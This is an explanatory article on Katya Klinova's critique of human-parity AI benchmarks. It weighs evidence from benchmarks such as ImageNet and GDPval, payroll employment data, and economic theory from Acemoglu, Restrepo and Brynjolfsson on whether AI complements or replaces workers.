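# Katya Klinova on human-parity benchmarks and AI that complements or replaces workers

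## Klinova's position and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often judge a system by whether it can label photographs, transcribe speech or answer questions about a text as well as a person does. Katya Klinova, who works on AI at the United Nations, thinks this habit is one reason the field produces so much technology that replaces workers. In *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, a chapter she drafted in 2021 for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, she treats it as one cause alongside tax law, migration policy and market pressures.

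In the How AI Happens podcast interview *Responsible AI Economics with Katya Klinova & The Partnership on AI*, Klinova said she went to Silicon Valley as a computer science graduate, expecting cheap computing to spread opportunity. After about a decade there, computing was much cheaper but worries about inequality had grown, so she returned to university to study economics. According to the OECD's profile *Katya Klinova*, she had worked at Google on growth strategies for early AI products and, at Harvard, researched AI and economic growth in poorer countries. She then led the labor and economy programs at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of more than 100 technology companies, labor and human rights groups and academic bodies. She now works at UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's innovation lab. According to Aspen Digital's profile *Katya Klinova*, she builds infrastructure there for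 beneficial AI capabilities that "the market is failing to deliver".

Her main statements on human parity come from her years at the Partnership. They include the chapter, the podcast and a 2021 GovAI seminar she gave with a colleague, *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*. In August 2023, Brookings published a commentary she wrote with the economist Anton Korinek.

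### The terms

Most of the vocabulary fits around a supermarket checkout.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score and rank AI systems. Aspen Digital's *Reclaiming AI for Development* describes it as a dataset with metrics attached. Suppose a research group collects ten thousand photographs of loose fruit and vegetables and counts how many each system names correctly. If cashiers name the same photographs, their score is the human baseline. If everyone then treats passing that score as success, the group has made a human-parity benchmark. The photographs do not determine what a company will later build with the winning system.

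One company might build a kiosk that recognizes the produce, so that shoppers check themselves out and the store needs fewer cashiers. Has labor demand fallen? That depends on more than the store, because labor demand means how much human work employers want to buy at given wages across the whole economy. If the kiosk cuts costs sharply and the store lowers its prices, shoppers have money left to spend elsewhere, and other employers may hire. Klinova calls a technology labor-saving if total labor demand falls in the end, and labor-using if it rises, so that workers receive some of the gain. (Real kiosks are her stock example of a poor bargain: the shopper does the cashier's work unpaid, and prices hardly move.)

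Another company might give the same recognition system to the cashier, who would no longer have to look up codes and could serve more people. If that makes cashiers more valuable to employers, the system complements them.

A technology can augment labor without making workers better off. Economists call a technology labor-augmenting when it raises the marginal product of labor, the output added by an extra hour of work. A system that times every scan and flags slow cashiers could do that while leaving them with the same wage and fewer breaks. Klinova explains that an employer who cannot observe effort has a reason to encourage it with bonuses and decent treatment. Once software makes effort fully visible, the employer can set targets and penalize whoever misses them. Because sellers of workplace surveillance often describe their products as helping workers, she gives little weight to a company's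 statement that its AI augments people.

Klinova acknowledges that "labor-saving" and "labor-using" are awkward terms because they describe outcomes, which nobody knows when a research project begins. Jobs may appear or vanish at suppliers and competitors. The same invention may also have both effects. Self-driving technology, for example, can displace drivers on ordinary roads and also take people into places too dangerous for a human driver. And nobody can observe what the same engineers would otherwise have built. Robert Seamans, an economist at New York University who responded to her at the GovAI seminar, thought the distinction could be drawn only after the fact, and concluded that governments should not tax technologies on a guess that they will replace labor. Klinova agreed that such a tax would be worrying, but still wanted governments to use their research funding to lay the groundwork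 for complementary technology.

### The argument

Klinova's position starts from income, which most people in the world earn by selling their labor. A lasting fall in what employers will pay for labor would therefore affect most households. A government can in principle tax those who gain from automation and support those who lose, but no such arrangement exists between countries. Klinova expects any political effort to create one to move more slowly than the technology.

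At the GovAI seminar she illustrated this with a photograph of self-order kiosks in a fast-food restaurant in South Africa. Companies had already paid to develop the kiosks for California and the rest of the United States, and installing more of them abroad cost so little that even workers on far lower wages could not compete. Unemployment in South Africa was 29 percent before the pandemic. She told the audience she was using the picture, which came from Twitter, because there were no data on how large such spillovers are, so her support for this step is a plausible mechanism and an anecdote.

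Klinova told the podcast How AI Happens that the world has some eight billion people who need a living, and real scarcities in areas such as health care and climate change where invention could help. Yet the AI field, she said, puts its best minds to work "to economize on the world's most abundant resource, which is human labor". She called this wasted innovation and described human-parity benchmarks as "potentially very wrong goals".

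Klinova's argument depends heavily on the word "abundant." Labor is plentiful worldwide but expensive in the places where companies build most AI, and a Californian restaurant chain that automates saves Californian wages. Klinova answers that closed borders make labor look scarcer to those companies than it is. But a plentiful resource can still be worth saving if doing so makes goods much cheaper, and she accepts that past automation did this. Her conclusion therefore needs another premise, that automation now yields too little, or arrives too fast, for the people it displaces to find other good work. She takes that premise from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. It also explains why she doubts that retraining is a complete remedy, since better-trained workers would compete for fewer places if the total number of good jobs is shrinking.

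### Four forces

To explain why researchers pursue the goals they do, Klinova borrows a framework from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In his 1999 book *Code*, Lessig proposed that four forces constrain what a person does: law, the market, social norms and "architecture". Architecture means the built environment in which the person acts, or simply the way the world is.

For the checkout, law sets the payroll tax on a cashier and the market sets the price of a kiosk. The two interact, since taxes, interest rates and limits on migration all change how much a firm saves by replacing someone. Norms and architecture are harder to tell apart. Klinova uses Lessig's test, under which a norm affects only people who know about it, while architecture affects people whether or not they know about it. A founder who has never heard that venture capitalists admire exponential user growth will not build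 a pitch around it, so that admiration is a norm. Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, helps even a founder who has never heard of it, so it is architecture.

Human-parity goals are part of both the norms of AI research and the datasets it uses. Beating the human baseline is a norm because researchers know it brings prizes and standing in the field. Researchers also depend on existing public datasets because large new ones are expensive to build. The popular public datasets already include a comparison with humans.

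Klinova also points to other structural features of the field. Recognition requires many experiments and therefore a great deal of computing power, which universities mostly lack. Between 2010 and 2019, the share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry rose from 44.4 to 65 percent. Companies judge their work by commercial measures. In 26 interviews that Klinova cites, practitioners of responsible AI reported having to translate their work into clicks, new users and revenue. This is decent evidence that companies neglect the social effects of their products. It has less to do with human parity, since a firm that counts clicks would also count them for a tool that helps workers.

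She also looks at what technologists hope for. *Star Trek* depicts a society that machines have freed from the need to work, and Amit Singhal, who ran Google Search until 2016, wanted the search engine to work like the computer in the series. Klinova remarks that the series contains very little about the policies that let everyone share in the plenty. She also cites a survey of 600 American technology founders and executives, 62.1 percent of whom picked "Don't Regulate and Do Redistribute" as the best description of their views. A developer who expects the government to compensate displaced workers presumably has less reason to avoid displacing them, but this is a guess, and Klinova writes that much remains to be understood about how such beliefs influence AI's development.

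### How far the claim goes

Klinova credits automation with raising incomes around the world and sees no need to ban it. She accepts that particular jobs can disappear, as long as new and better ones replace them and the people affected can realistically acquire the skills. She also concedes that engineers could combine machine vision and speech recognition into tools that complement workers, but she denies that this will happen while the field's goal is still to outperform people. She supports this strong prediction more with reasoning about incentives than with cases.

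Klinova writes that the world needs plenty of good jobs, at least until it finds a reliable way to separate income, status and dignity from employment worldwide.

When Korinek chaired the GovAI seminar, he asked Klinova what use it would be to share prosperity through work if machines could do potentially every job better and more cheaply than people, so that market wages no longer covered subsistence. Klinova replied that the period before then had to be dealt with first. If good jobs vanish too quickly, she argued, public anger could stop AI progress, so keeping people in work is a condition for reaching the future he described. She said that institutions for redistribution have to develop at the same pace as the technology. People's well-being may eventually have to stop depending on their jobs, she added, but even the boldest basic-income proposals she knew of offered only about $10,000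 to $13,000 a year. Stephanie Bell, her co-presenter, thought it easier to persuade some companies to give up a little profit than to get large-scale redistribution through present-day politics.

In their 2023 Brookings commentary, Klinova and Korinek proposed considering a "seed" universal basic income as insurance in case steering fails. Payments would start very small and stay that way while workers prosper. If workers' share of national income falls, or machines displace people on a large scale, the payments would rise automatically, without a new political fight. Klinova and Korinek also allowed that humanity might be much happier if machines did far more of the valuable work. This partly answers Korinek's question from two years before. It does less for the restaurant worker in South Africa, because they do not explain how the money would reach people in other countries.

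### Whether anyone can choose

All of this assumes that people can influence which technologies are developed. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, deny this. In *The future of AI is already written*, they call the choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them a false one.

Barnett and colleagues argue partly from history. Inventions tend to appear soon after their prerequisites do, and often two people make them independently, as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 when they discovered the same process for smelting aluminum on different continents. Societies with no contact separately developed writing, metallurgy and bureaucracy. Governments have managed to restrain technologies with good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but have failed to restrain those that offer something unique,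 such as nuclear weapons. Their other argument is economic. A cleaner with a better vacuum must still be in every room, while a thousand robots that work alone can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect AI to augment people in the short run, while it remains limited, and to replace them in the long run because replacement will be more competitive.

Klinova had answered the general view four years earlier, writing that the direction of technology depends on choices innovators make in pursuit of their interests and under constraints from the market, the law and the norms of their field. If those constraints change, the choices change too. In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied directly to the Mechanize essay. He rejects total determinism and holds that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

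The historical examples are good evidence that an invention will come eventually, but much weaker evidence about when it comes, what else comes first, or who receives the income from it. Klinova's argument is mostly about those things. One laboratory's restraint does achieve little if a rival builds the same system the next year, which counts against her. That supports working on norms and laws that bind many laboratories at once, as she proposes, but it also means a country that declines to take part can undo much of their effect.

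The two sides are closer on the facts than their language suggests. Barnett and colleagues grant that societies may be able to delay or regulate a technology even if they cannot forgo it. They consider delay harmful because medical cures would arrive later and people would miss out on growth. Delay is much of what Klinova wants, because it would give governments time to work out how to support people who can no longer earn a living by working.

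## Evidence from benchmarks, stated aims and employment data

Human-parity benchmarks can lead to job losses only if researchers take their goals from the benchmarks, companies turn those goals into products, and the products lower the demand for labor. Klinova's own evidence is mostly about how researchers choose their goals.

### Four benchmarks in 2021

Klinova reviewed four of the tests that the AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI, used to measure technical progress in 2021.

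ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labeled photographs. Researchers measure how often a program's best guess at an image's label is correct, and how often the correct label is among its five best guesses. Between 2013 and 2021, the first rate rose from just over 60 percent to 86.5 percent. The second rose from just under 85 percent to 97.9 percent, which Klinova describes as "beating" human performance. LibriSpeech consists of more than a thousand hours of audiobooks, which a program has to transcribe. In April 2021, the best systems got 1.4 percent of words wrong in good conditions and 2.6 percent in noisy ones.

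SuperGLUE combines eight tests of English comprehension into one score. Its designers released it in 2019, after programs had overtaken non-expert people on GLUE, its easier predecessor. Its leaderboard includes a human baseline of 89.8, and the leading team had scored 90.4 when Klinova wrote. Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) has 290,000 questions about scenes from films. One image shows two people and a basket of money, and the question is how one of them got the money. The program must choose the right answer out of four (by playing music) and then the right reason out of four (both are holding instruments, so they were probably busking). People scored 85. The best score by a program rose from 44 in 2018 to 70.8 in 2020.

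These scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the model's results on operating a computer, browsing the web and research mathematics. Testers still compare machines with people, though. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 abstract puzzle environments that come without instructions. According to an October 2026 report by the news site EconoTimes, the foundation that runs the test found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in one setup, needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

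Klinova writes that all four of her benchmarks "unambiguously map" to the goal of automating or imitating basic human abilities. This is easy to accept for SuperGLUE and VCR, whose leaderboards include a human score to beat. For LibriSpeech, however, she gives only an error rate and no human score. A low error rate is as useful to a company that captions television for deaf viewers as to one that wants to replace its typists. The benchmarks are good evidence that researchers measure machines against people, but they are not enough to show that researchers want to replace people.

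### What laboratories and scientists say they want

To find out what researchers were aiming for, Klinova looked at how leading laboratories described themselves. In June 2021, she copied a statement from the website of each of the ten organizations with the most authors at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning.

Four of the ten were companies. Microsoft wrote about machines that "complement human reasoning", while Google, DeepMind and Facebook wrote about advancing the state of the art. Among the universities, MIT and Carnegie Mellon mentioned helping people or improving how they work, and Stanford and Princeton mentioned interaction between people and machines. Berkeley and UCLA listed their research areas.

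None of the ten statements mentions replacing or outperforming workers. Klinova infers that aim from the term "state of the art", because the AI Index defined it by progress in vision, language, speech and reasoning, and researchers in those areas measured their systems against people. Her inference is fair, but it is an interpretation of the term rather than a stated aim. She also gives little weight to Microsoft's sentence, as she does to any company's claim to augment people. But if a company's use of that phrase is weak evidence of its aims, the phrase's absence from Google's website must be weak evidence too.

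Individual scientists have been blunter. Klinova quotes a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher: "The field's goal has always been to create human-level or superhuman AI." She also retells a story from Raj Reddy, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. At Stanford in 1966, Reddy watched a young researcher trying to work out molecular structures by computer and wondered why the researcher did not choose "a real AI problem like chess or language or robotics". Reddy had changed his mind about chemistry by the time he told the story in a 1988 speech, but in that speech he proposed judging the field by how well computers did on the tasks in which people show intelligence.

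OpenAI has come even closer to the goal Klinova describes. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reported the company's view that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably marks the arrival of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines this as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition combines autonomy, superiority to people and paid work, and is far more explicit than anything in the 2021 table.

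However, the dates don't fit well with the idea that benchmarks gave researchers this goal. Reddy's remarks are older than all four of Klinova's benchmarks, and OpenAI adopted its charter in 2018, before SuperGLUE existed. People seem to have wanted human-level machines first and written tests for them afterwards. The tests may still have encouraged researchers to keep pursuing the goal, especially young researchers who needed a recognized result.

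### *Star Trek* and the founders

Klinova traces the goal partly to fiction. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, is said to have taken up computer science and robotics after reading Isaac Asimov's stories of benign robots and enlightened engineers. *Star Trek*, which draws on Asimov, added the Replicator, a device that makes almost any object instantly and for free. Start-ups still raise money to build gadgets "from *Star Trek*". Klinova borrows the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for such a vision of a desirable future that a community shares and works toward. Google was happy to publicize its search chief's dream of building the ship's computer, which she takes as a sign that the wider public likes the vision too.

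That example can also support the opposite conclusion. The computer on the *Enterprise* answers questions, and the crew decides what to do. A search engine modeled on it is closer to an assistant than to a substitute.

The technology founders and executives surveyed, most of them millionaires, had raised more than $19.6 billion in venture capital. The majority who chose "Don't Regulate and Do Redistribute" expected the government to tax and redistribute wealth, and they supported universal health care. A large majority of all respondents also wanted weaker unions and thought it was too hard to fire people. Klinova leaves open whether they sincerely believed that redistribution would be enough or found that belief convenient. She reports their opinions but not what they built, so to connect the two, someone would have to check whether founders with these views build more labor-saving technology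 than other founders.

Websites, favorite stories and opinion surveys can show what people in a field admire. They also suggest that complementing workers was not a common declared aim among AI companies in 2021. But they cannot separate the influence of an admired goal from the influence of wages, because a firm that wants a smaller payroll has reason to buy the same technology whatever stories inspired its developers.

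### A benchmark made of paid work

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks drawn from people's jobs. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues describe starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector they picked the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that most of the work was digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, who include lawyers, nurses, software developers and film editors, together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

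Other professionals from the same occupation graded 220 of the tasks blind. For each task, they received the request, the reference files and several unlabeled pieces of finished work, some by a human expert and some by AI models. They ranked the pieces, and a model's score is the share of its work that they judged as good as the expert's or better. A comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two graders reached the same verdict only 71 percent of the time.

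In the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 47.6 percent, just short of parity. OpenAI later reported much higher scores: 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI published no GDPval score with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model evaluator, has run Astra on GDPval tasks.

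GDPval is a human-parity benchmark in the full sense, and its designers used wages to decide which occupations to include. Yet OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presents it as a way to learn how AI might support professionals by taking over routine tasks, leaving people more time for creative work and judgment. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that the models are roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, but cautions that these figures exclude human oversight.

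Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens when the oversight goes back in. Suppose an expert asks the model for an attempt and checks it. If it is good enough, the job is done, and if not, the expert does the whole task alone. Let *M* be the model's working time, *R* the time for the check, *H* the time an expert needs unaided, and *w* the share of attempts that are good enough. The expected time is then

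*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task alone (*H*) and 109 minutes to review a model's output (*R*). GPT-5 took under five minutes and had a win rate (*w*) of 39 percent. An expert who tries GPT-5 once, then does the task alone if the output isn't good enough, would take about 360 minutes on average, which is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. An expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough would be 1.39 times faster. The two approaches would be 1.18 and 1.63 times cheaper, respectively. With the older GPT-4o, whose *w* was 12.5 percent, the expert would have lost time.

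This is calculated from separate measurements rather than from a trial in which experts worked with the model. It also omits the cost of disastrous mistakes. Other professionals reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost to a human and rated about 3 percent of it catastrophic, for example because it contained a wrong diagnosis or would have insulted a customer.

Klinova's argument leaves out a point that the formula shows. The score an employer could use to judge how often a model can stand in for an expert also determines how much time the model saves an expert who stays. With GPT-5.5's score in the formula and everything else unchanged, an expert who tries the model once is about 2.3 times faster. Progress on a parity benchmark can therefore make a worker more productive, but it may not make the job better, since the expert would spend more than 60 percent of the remaining time checking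 the model's work.

### Parity without much upheaval

In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI progress, wrote in *How close is AI to taking my job?* that GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval while the economic effects of AI "remain muted". The researcher's explanation was that benchmark tasks have to be clean and self-contained so that graders can score them regularly, while real work is messy. Patwardhan and colleagues had seen a version of this when they cut their instructions to 42 percent of the original length. GPT-5 then had to work out what was wanted and where to find the data, and its results got worse.

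The Epoch AI researcher then tried to hand over three pieces of real work to AI tools. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a newsletter article that, after about forty comments, still seemed easier to rewrite from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied a finished article onto the newsletter's website but made up the footnotes.

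These models are now old, but Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that Epoch AI had tested six newer ones on its own work and none met its standard for employees. The six included the two models that led Epoch AI's general index of AI capability. One employer judging its own kind of work is a small sample, but both trials suggest that a model can match professionals on a well-specified task long before a company can do without them. If so, the delay between parity and replacement is longer than Klinova's language implies. That would not refute her argument, since electricity and computers also took decades to spread through the economy.

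### From research to products

At the GovAI seminar, Robert Seamans said that he, the economist James Bessen and other colleagues had asked AI start-ups about the goals of their products, allowing several answers. The most common were making better predictions or decisions, managing and understanding data, and gaining new capabilities. "Automate routine tasks" and "reduce labor costs" were not among the top answers. Seamans concluded that firms were using AI mostly to augment people.

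The survey counts against a simple version of Klinova's claim, since the ranking should have looked different if research goals carried over directly into products, but how strongly it counts is less clear. The answers came from sellers, who have reason to describe a product as offering "better decisions" rather than "fewer staff". The categories also overlap, because software that predicts demand better than an analyst may leave the analyst with nothing to do. And start-ups in 2021 were selling narrower tools than today's general-purpose models.

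Klinova did not dispute the survey, and she agreed with Seamans that measurement was the hard part. Stephanie Bell objected more directly. She said that many so-called augmentation technologies are a harsher form of an old style of factory management, and that Amazon warehouses with AI-enabled robots had much higher injury rates than those without.

Seamans also showed the error rate on ImageNet falling year by year, next to a chart of venture capital going into AI start-ups. He took the investment as a sign that laboratory breakthroughs had commercial uses. However, the funding began to climb steeply around 2010, years before programs overtook people on ImageNet in 2015 or 2016. This suggests that investors were paying for accuracy, or the prospect of it, regardless of the human score.

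### From products to jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025 by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. (Brynjolfsson had earlier warned of a "Turing Trap", an argument close to Klinova's.) They used monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, and tracked employment in each group by age.

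After generative AI came into wide use in late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed occupations. A revised estimate in November 2025 put the fall at 16 percent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed little, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people.

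Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also distinguished between two ways of using AI, drawing on Anthropic's classification of conversations with its Claude models. In some conversations the user handed over a task entirely, while in others the user worked through it with the model, for instance to learn something or check a draft. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over tasks was common, but did not fall in the same way where people mostly worked with the model.

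This is the closest anyone has come to measuring Klinova's distinction between AI that complements workers and AI that replaces them. The result fits her concern about replacement but fits her account of the cause less well, because both patterns of use involved the same family of models, trained toward the same goals and scored on the same tests. The differences were in the occupation and how people in it chose to work.

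The main dispute is whether AI caused the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back around the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firm in the same month, so trouble that hit a whole firm equally cannot explain the gap. The gap also remained when they excluded technology companies. But a firm under pressure often stops recruiting juniors before it dismisses anyone, and it may do so first in the occupations that had grown fastest. Comparing workers within firms does not rule this out. AI seems likely to explain part of the decline, but how much is uncertain.

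Even a firm answer would not settle whether AI is labor-saving in Klinova's sense, because that depends on total demand for labor across the economy, and the payroll study only compares some workers with others. Seamans had explained at GovAI why this matters, citing work by the economists David Autor and Anna Salomons on earlier rises in productivity. Employment fell in the industries where productivity rose, but job growth among their suppliers and from extra consumer spending more than offset the losses. Seamans's own research with Edward Felten and Manav Raj pointed to a different worry. Over a decade, jobs and wages grew faster in well-paid occupations that were more exposed to AI, while jobs grew more slowly in exposed low-paid occupations. The young software developers in the payroll data do not fit that older pattern, which may no longer hold.

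### Whether a different test would change the product

Klinova's proposal to change the field's goals depends on companies building different products if researchers adopt different benchmarks. None of this evidence tests that directly. A proper test, which nobody seems to have done, would compare areas of AI that adopted human-parity leaderboards at different times, or not at all, and track the products that came out of each.

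There is evidence for part of this argument. OpenAI gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. So a company can use a benchmark as a training target. Klinova's best example is the Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the American military's research agency, first ran in 2004 to speed up the development of self-driving vehicles. In a little over a decade, private investors put tens of billions of dollars into the technology. The contest surely helped, but carmakers and software companies had commercial reasons to want driverless cars anyway, and there is no comparison case without the contest.

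Money also influences which abilities companies try to improve. The Epoch AI researcher expected AI to improve more slowly at writing than at coding, partly because progress in writing is hard to measure and partly because writing pays less. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Better tests could redirect research, as Klinova hopes, if an ability improves slowly because it is hard to measure, but they would do little if the cause is a small market, unless companies also expected to earn money from passing them.

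## The economic theory, compared with Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu

Judging whether a technology lowers total demand for labor requires tracing its effects well beyond the firm that installs it. In *AI and Shared Prosperity*, Klinova and Korinek (2021) offer seven questions to help engineers and executives with no training in economics do this.

### From one firm to the whole economy

Klinova and Korinek apply their questions to customer service chatbots, starting with direct effects inside the firm. Chatbots displace service agents, many of them in the United States, India and the Philippines, and create jobs for people who build, sell and maintain the chatbots. One chatbot developer can serve many companies, so the new jobs are probably fewer than the jobs lost, and most of the new jobs require a degree.

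A company that spends less on support may then cut its prices, sell more and hire more people in other roles. It rents less office space, but if its sales grow it buys more from its other suppliers. Competitors may lose customers and lay off staff. Customers can spend what they save elsewhere, which supports jobs in unrelated industries. The displaced agents look for other work and push down wages where they apply. Klinova and Korinek expect these effects to increase inequality overall.

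Driverless grocery vans would be a little better for workers. Many households do the unpaid work of fetching their own groceries. If they switched to delivery, stores would need more people to pick and pack orders, and some former delivery drivers could do that work. But people buy hardly any more food when delivery gets cheaper, so suppliers would gain little.

The questions show the direction of each effect but not its size, and the answer often depends on the size. Suppose AI lets every worker produce 10 percent more per hour. If the firm cannot sell more, it needs roughly 10 percent fewer workers. It keeps them all only if it cuts its price and sales also rise by about 10 percent. This gives Klinova a second reason, besides surveillance, to doubt products that "augment" people.

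### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo study the same problem for a whole economy. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. When automation moves a task to machines, labor's share of income falls (the displacement effect). Automation also makes production cheaper, which increases output and the demand for people in the tasks they still do (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks for people, which raises labor's share (the reinstatement effect).

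The wage bill, meaning everything employers pay workers, is output multiplied by labor's share of it. For small changes, therefore:

growth in the wage bill = growth in output + growth in labor's share

This is true by definition and doesn't identify causes, but it shows how much growth automation has to produce to keep total wages from falling. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson report in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) that labor's share in American manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. Manufacturing output, measured as value added, had to grow by 61 percent over those 35 years to keep total wages where they were. For the whole American economy, where labor's share fell from 58 to 52 percent, the required growth was about 12 percent.

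Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks kept pace with automation in the United States for four decades after the Second World War, but that displacement far outpaced new tasks over the next three. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) reproduces these estimates and adds that new tasks tended to help people with little education until 1987 and favored the highly educated afterwards.

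The estimates come from data on labor's share of output rather than a count of tasks, and factors other than automation can change that share. Siddarth and colleagues also mention growing market power and weaker regulation, although they put automation first. The data end in 2017, before generative AI. They are good evidence that new work does not automatically replace old work, but they cannot show how much new work AI will create.

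In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoğlu and Johnson (2023) explain why higher productivity may not lead to hiring. Productivity statistics measure average output per worker, while a firm deciding whether to hire considers what one more worker would add. An attendant who watches ten self-checkout kiosks serves far more shoppers than a cashier, but a second attendant might add almost nothing.

### So-so automation

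Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that displaces workers while raising productivity very little. Klinova puts many self-service systems in this category, including telephone voice menus, which let companies employ fewer people but make customers spend longer on the call.

An invented example shows why the size of the saving matters. A supermarket chain employs 60 cashiers at $40,000 a year each, or $2.4 million in all. One type of machine could replace them all at a cost of $38,000 a year per cashier, and another could do so for $8,000. The first would save the chain $120,000 a year and the second $1.92 million. If the chain passes all of the saving on to customers, and they spend it on goods whose price is 60 percent wages, made by people who also earn $40,000, the spending would support about 2 jobs elsewhere with the first machine and 29 with the second,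 compared with the 60 lost in either case.

The example leaves out any extra sales at the supermarket, any new tasks, and the jobs of people who make the machines. If 60 percent of each machine's cost also went to wages of $40,000, the expensive machine would support about 34 jobs among its makers and the cheap one about 7, bringing the total to 36 in both cases. Shoppers would still prefer the cheap machine because their money would buy more. The case against so-so automation is therefore strongest when the price of the machine goes mainly to its owners or to a few well-paid engineers. Acemoglu and colleagues say that this indirect job creation is hard to measure but that studies of the postwar United States tend to find it small.

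Siddarth and colleagues argue that progress harms workers most when a machine is near human parity, because it is then good enough to replace people but not much better than they are. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation could be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them. However, benchmark scores usually measure quality and leave out cost. A model that only matches a professional's quality, but at a hundredth of the price, is more like the $8,000 machine.

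### Why labor costs more than it should

Klinova argues that public policy pushes companies toward automation by making labor artificially expensive. Much of the industrialized world taxes labor more heavily than capital. She cites work by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo, who concluded that in the 2010s the United States taxed labor too much and capital too little, which led to too much automation. A payroll tax of a few thousand dollars per cashier could lead a chain to buy a machine that costs about as much as a cashier. It would not change the decision about the $8,000 machine, so the tax mostly encourages the least valuable automation.

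Closed borders have a similar effect. The wage gap between rich and poor countries is far larger than the price difference any tariff creates, so companies in rich countries invent machines to make up for a shortage of workers that migration rules help create. Klinova gives the example of trucking. An industry association expected the United States to be 160,000 drivers short by 2028, and the country could fill that gap with immigrants. Driverless trucks could instead displace all 3.6 million American truck drivers and many more abroad. She accepts that safer roads might justify driverless trucks, but sees less reason to develop machines that replace nurses.

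The machines then spread to countries with plenty of workers. Klinova cites research on Tanzanian and Ethiopian manufacturers, which suggests that global trends lead African firms to adopt equipment that needs few workers, even though their countries lack jobs. This research supports her worry about poorer countries better than a photograph of kiosks does, though it concerns factories and not AI.

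Taxes are the easiest to test and to change of all the causes Klinova proposes. But she also accepts that, without other distortions, the right taxes would produce the right amount of automation. To that extent, her argument supports tax reform and does not involve benchmarks.

### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson is more concerned with power. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if its answers could pass for a person's, and Brynjolfsson thinks researchers have been trying to imitate people ever since. Workers can insist on a share of the gains when a machine lets them do something new, because employers still need them, but they lose that power when a machine imitates them and employers can do without them. The trap is that even if a government shared out the wealth, those living on it would depend on whoever controlled the machines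 and would have no means of improving their position.

Part of his reasoning is that a company cannot buy the knowledge in an experienced worker's head, so it has to keep the worker content. Once software contains the same knowledge, the company can own, copy and sell it.

Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines to do all the work of his time, from herding sheep to making pots. The Greeks would have had endless leisure but no modern medicine, because most of the wealth created since then came from new goods and services rather than cheaper old ones. This comparison assumes that the machines cannot invent. A machine that could do research might supply the new goods as well, in which case the argument about value would fail and the argument about power would become stronger.

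Brynjolfsson blames technologists, executives and policymakers for favoring AI that replaces workers. Technologists like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that the task is possible, which makes it a safe project for a graduate student. Executives see labor as their largest cost, and find it easier to swap a machine into an existing job than to redesign the business. Policymakers tax work more than capital. In 2021 the top federal rate in the United States was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson wants to correct these incentives without slowing technology down, and to replace Turing's test with benchmarks for things that people could not do alone.

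### Acemoglu and "pro-worker AI"

*How AI Fails Us* comes closest to Klinova's complaint about benchmarks. Siddarth and colleagues find little theoretical reason to treat human parity as a useful target. They prefer work like DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a task computers already did better than people. Its results help medical researchers do their own work.

Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five types of technology and illustrate them mostly with examples from electrical work.

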